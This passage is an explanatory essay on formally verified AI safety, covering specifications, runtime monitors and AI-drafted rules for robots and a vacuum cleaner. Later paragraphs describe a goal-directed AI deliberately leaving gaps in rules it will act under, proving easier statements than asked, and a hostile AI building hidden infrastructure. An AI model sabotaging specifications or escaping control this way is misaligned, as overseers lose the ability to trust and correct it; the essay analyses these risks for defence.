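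Where a system includes people, the model can allow for a range of behaviour instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose the model of a hospital lets anyone move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, and the specification requires the robot to be stationary whenever someone touches it. A robot travelling at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² takes half a second and 0.25 metres to stop. A person can cover 1.5 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking when anyone comes within 1.75 metres. At 0.2 m/s, the distance falls to 0.31 metres, so the robot has to move slowly in a crowded corridor.

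The same method works badly for a chatbot. If the model allows readers to do anything with an answer, some reader could misuse almost any answer, so the filter would have to refuse nearly every one.

Some useful rules need very little modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each requested sequence with a list, without simulating a human body. A list of banned sequences could miss an altered pathogen, while a list of approved ones would be safer but less useful for research. A commenter on Dickson's essay criticises him for attacking a much more ambitious proposal than the DNA synthesisers.

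Dalrymple and colleagues propose applying a full set of rules to a self-driving car in situations its designers have modelled and a smaller set everywhere else. A backup system enforces the smaller set and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. During the journey, monitors check whether the main model's assumptions still hold. This is a sensible way to handle an open-ended world, although a monitor can check only assumptions someone has stated.

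Omohundro aims to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, not to prove that an AI will always behave well. He argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems if engineers design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge" and said his long-term designs would require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

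### When an AI helps write the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make specifications easier to write, because AI systems could suggest them, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates differ. There is some evidence that current models can already suggest specifications for small programs. A research summary on the website ScienceToStartup reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER, and that 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own scoring. There is no such benchmark for scoring the specification of a hospital.

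An AI that helps write specifications can introduce errors that a proof checker won't catch. The checker rejects a bad proof, whoever wrote it, but accepts a correct proof of a specification that is too weak. Suppose an AI drafts the vacuum cleaner's rules and counts a contact as a collision only above 50 newtons. Every proof may be correct, but the rules would still allow the cleaner to push open a gate that gives way at 20 newtons.

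Such gaps can become more common without any intent to deceive, because weak specifications are usually easier to satisfy. Suppose 5% of an AI's draft specifications are too weak, and a proof search succeeds for 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. If the designers keep the drafts for which the search succeeds, about 19% of them will be too weak. In the extreme case, a draft's assumptions contradict one another. Every statement then follows from them, so the proof succeeds but applies to no possible situation.

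The AI that writes the rules may also make the same mistakes as the AI that acts under them. In Dalrymple's original plan, frontier models would help write the world model and the specification, and a frontier model would become the controller. If all three came from the same model, and that model didn't connect child gates with toddlers, the specification might omit the gate and the controller might open it.

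An accidental gap in the rules matters only if the controller can gain from it. A model with goals of its own would be more dangerous because, if it expected to act under the rules, it could deliberately leave a gap that served those goals. Ammann lists a version of this problem among the programme's open questions. The programme assumes that AI can help without being trusted blindly, but how much it can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

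One safeguard is to settle what the AI has to prove before it starts. In 2026, AI agents wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a separate program confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Mathlib, a standard library of formal mathematics. The developer gasstationmanager (2026) recommends something similar for all AI-written proofs in *Updates*, which is to keep the theorem statements in their own directory and use a tool to compare the finished proofs with them. This stops an AI from proving an easier statement than the one people asked for. However, Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians already agreed on what it meant.

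People can't separate the two jobs this way if they leave both to the AI. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude write a formal version of some software and received 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't show the code is correct, because a proof verifies only its own model and specification. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to model and what to assume.

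Ammann likewise expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds tools that help people audit them by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the vacuum cleaner, a second, independently trained model could draft its own rules, and a solver could search for actions that one draft allows and the other forbids. If the second draft set the limit at 5 newtons instead of 50, the search would find the push that opens the gate, and a person could decide whether to allow it. The search would miss that push if both drafts set the limit at 50, because both would allow it.
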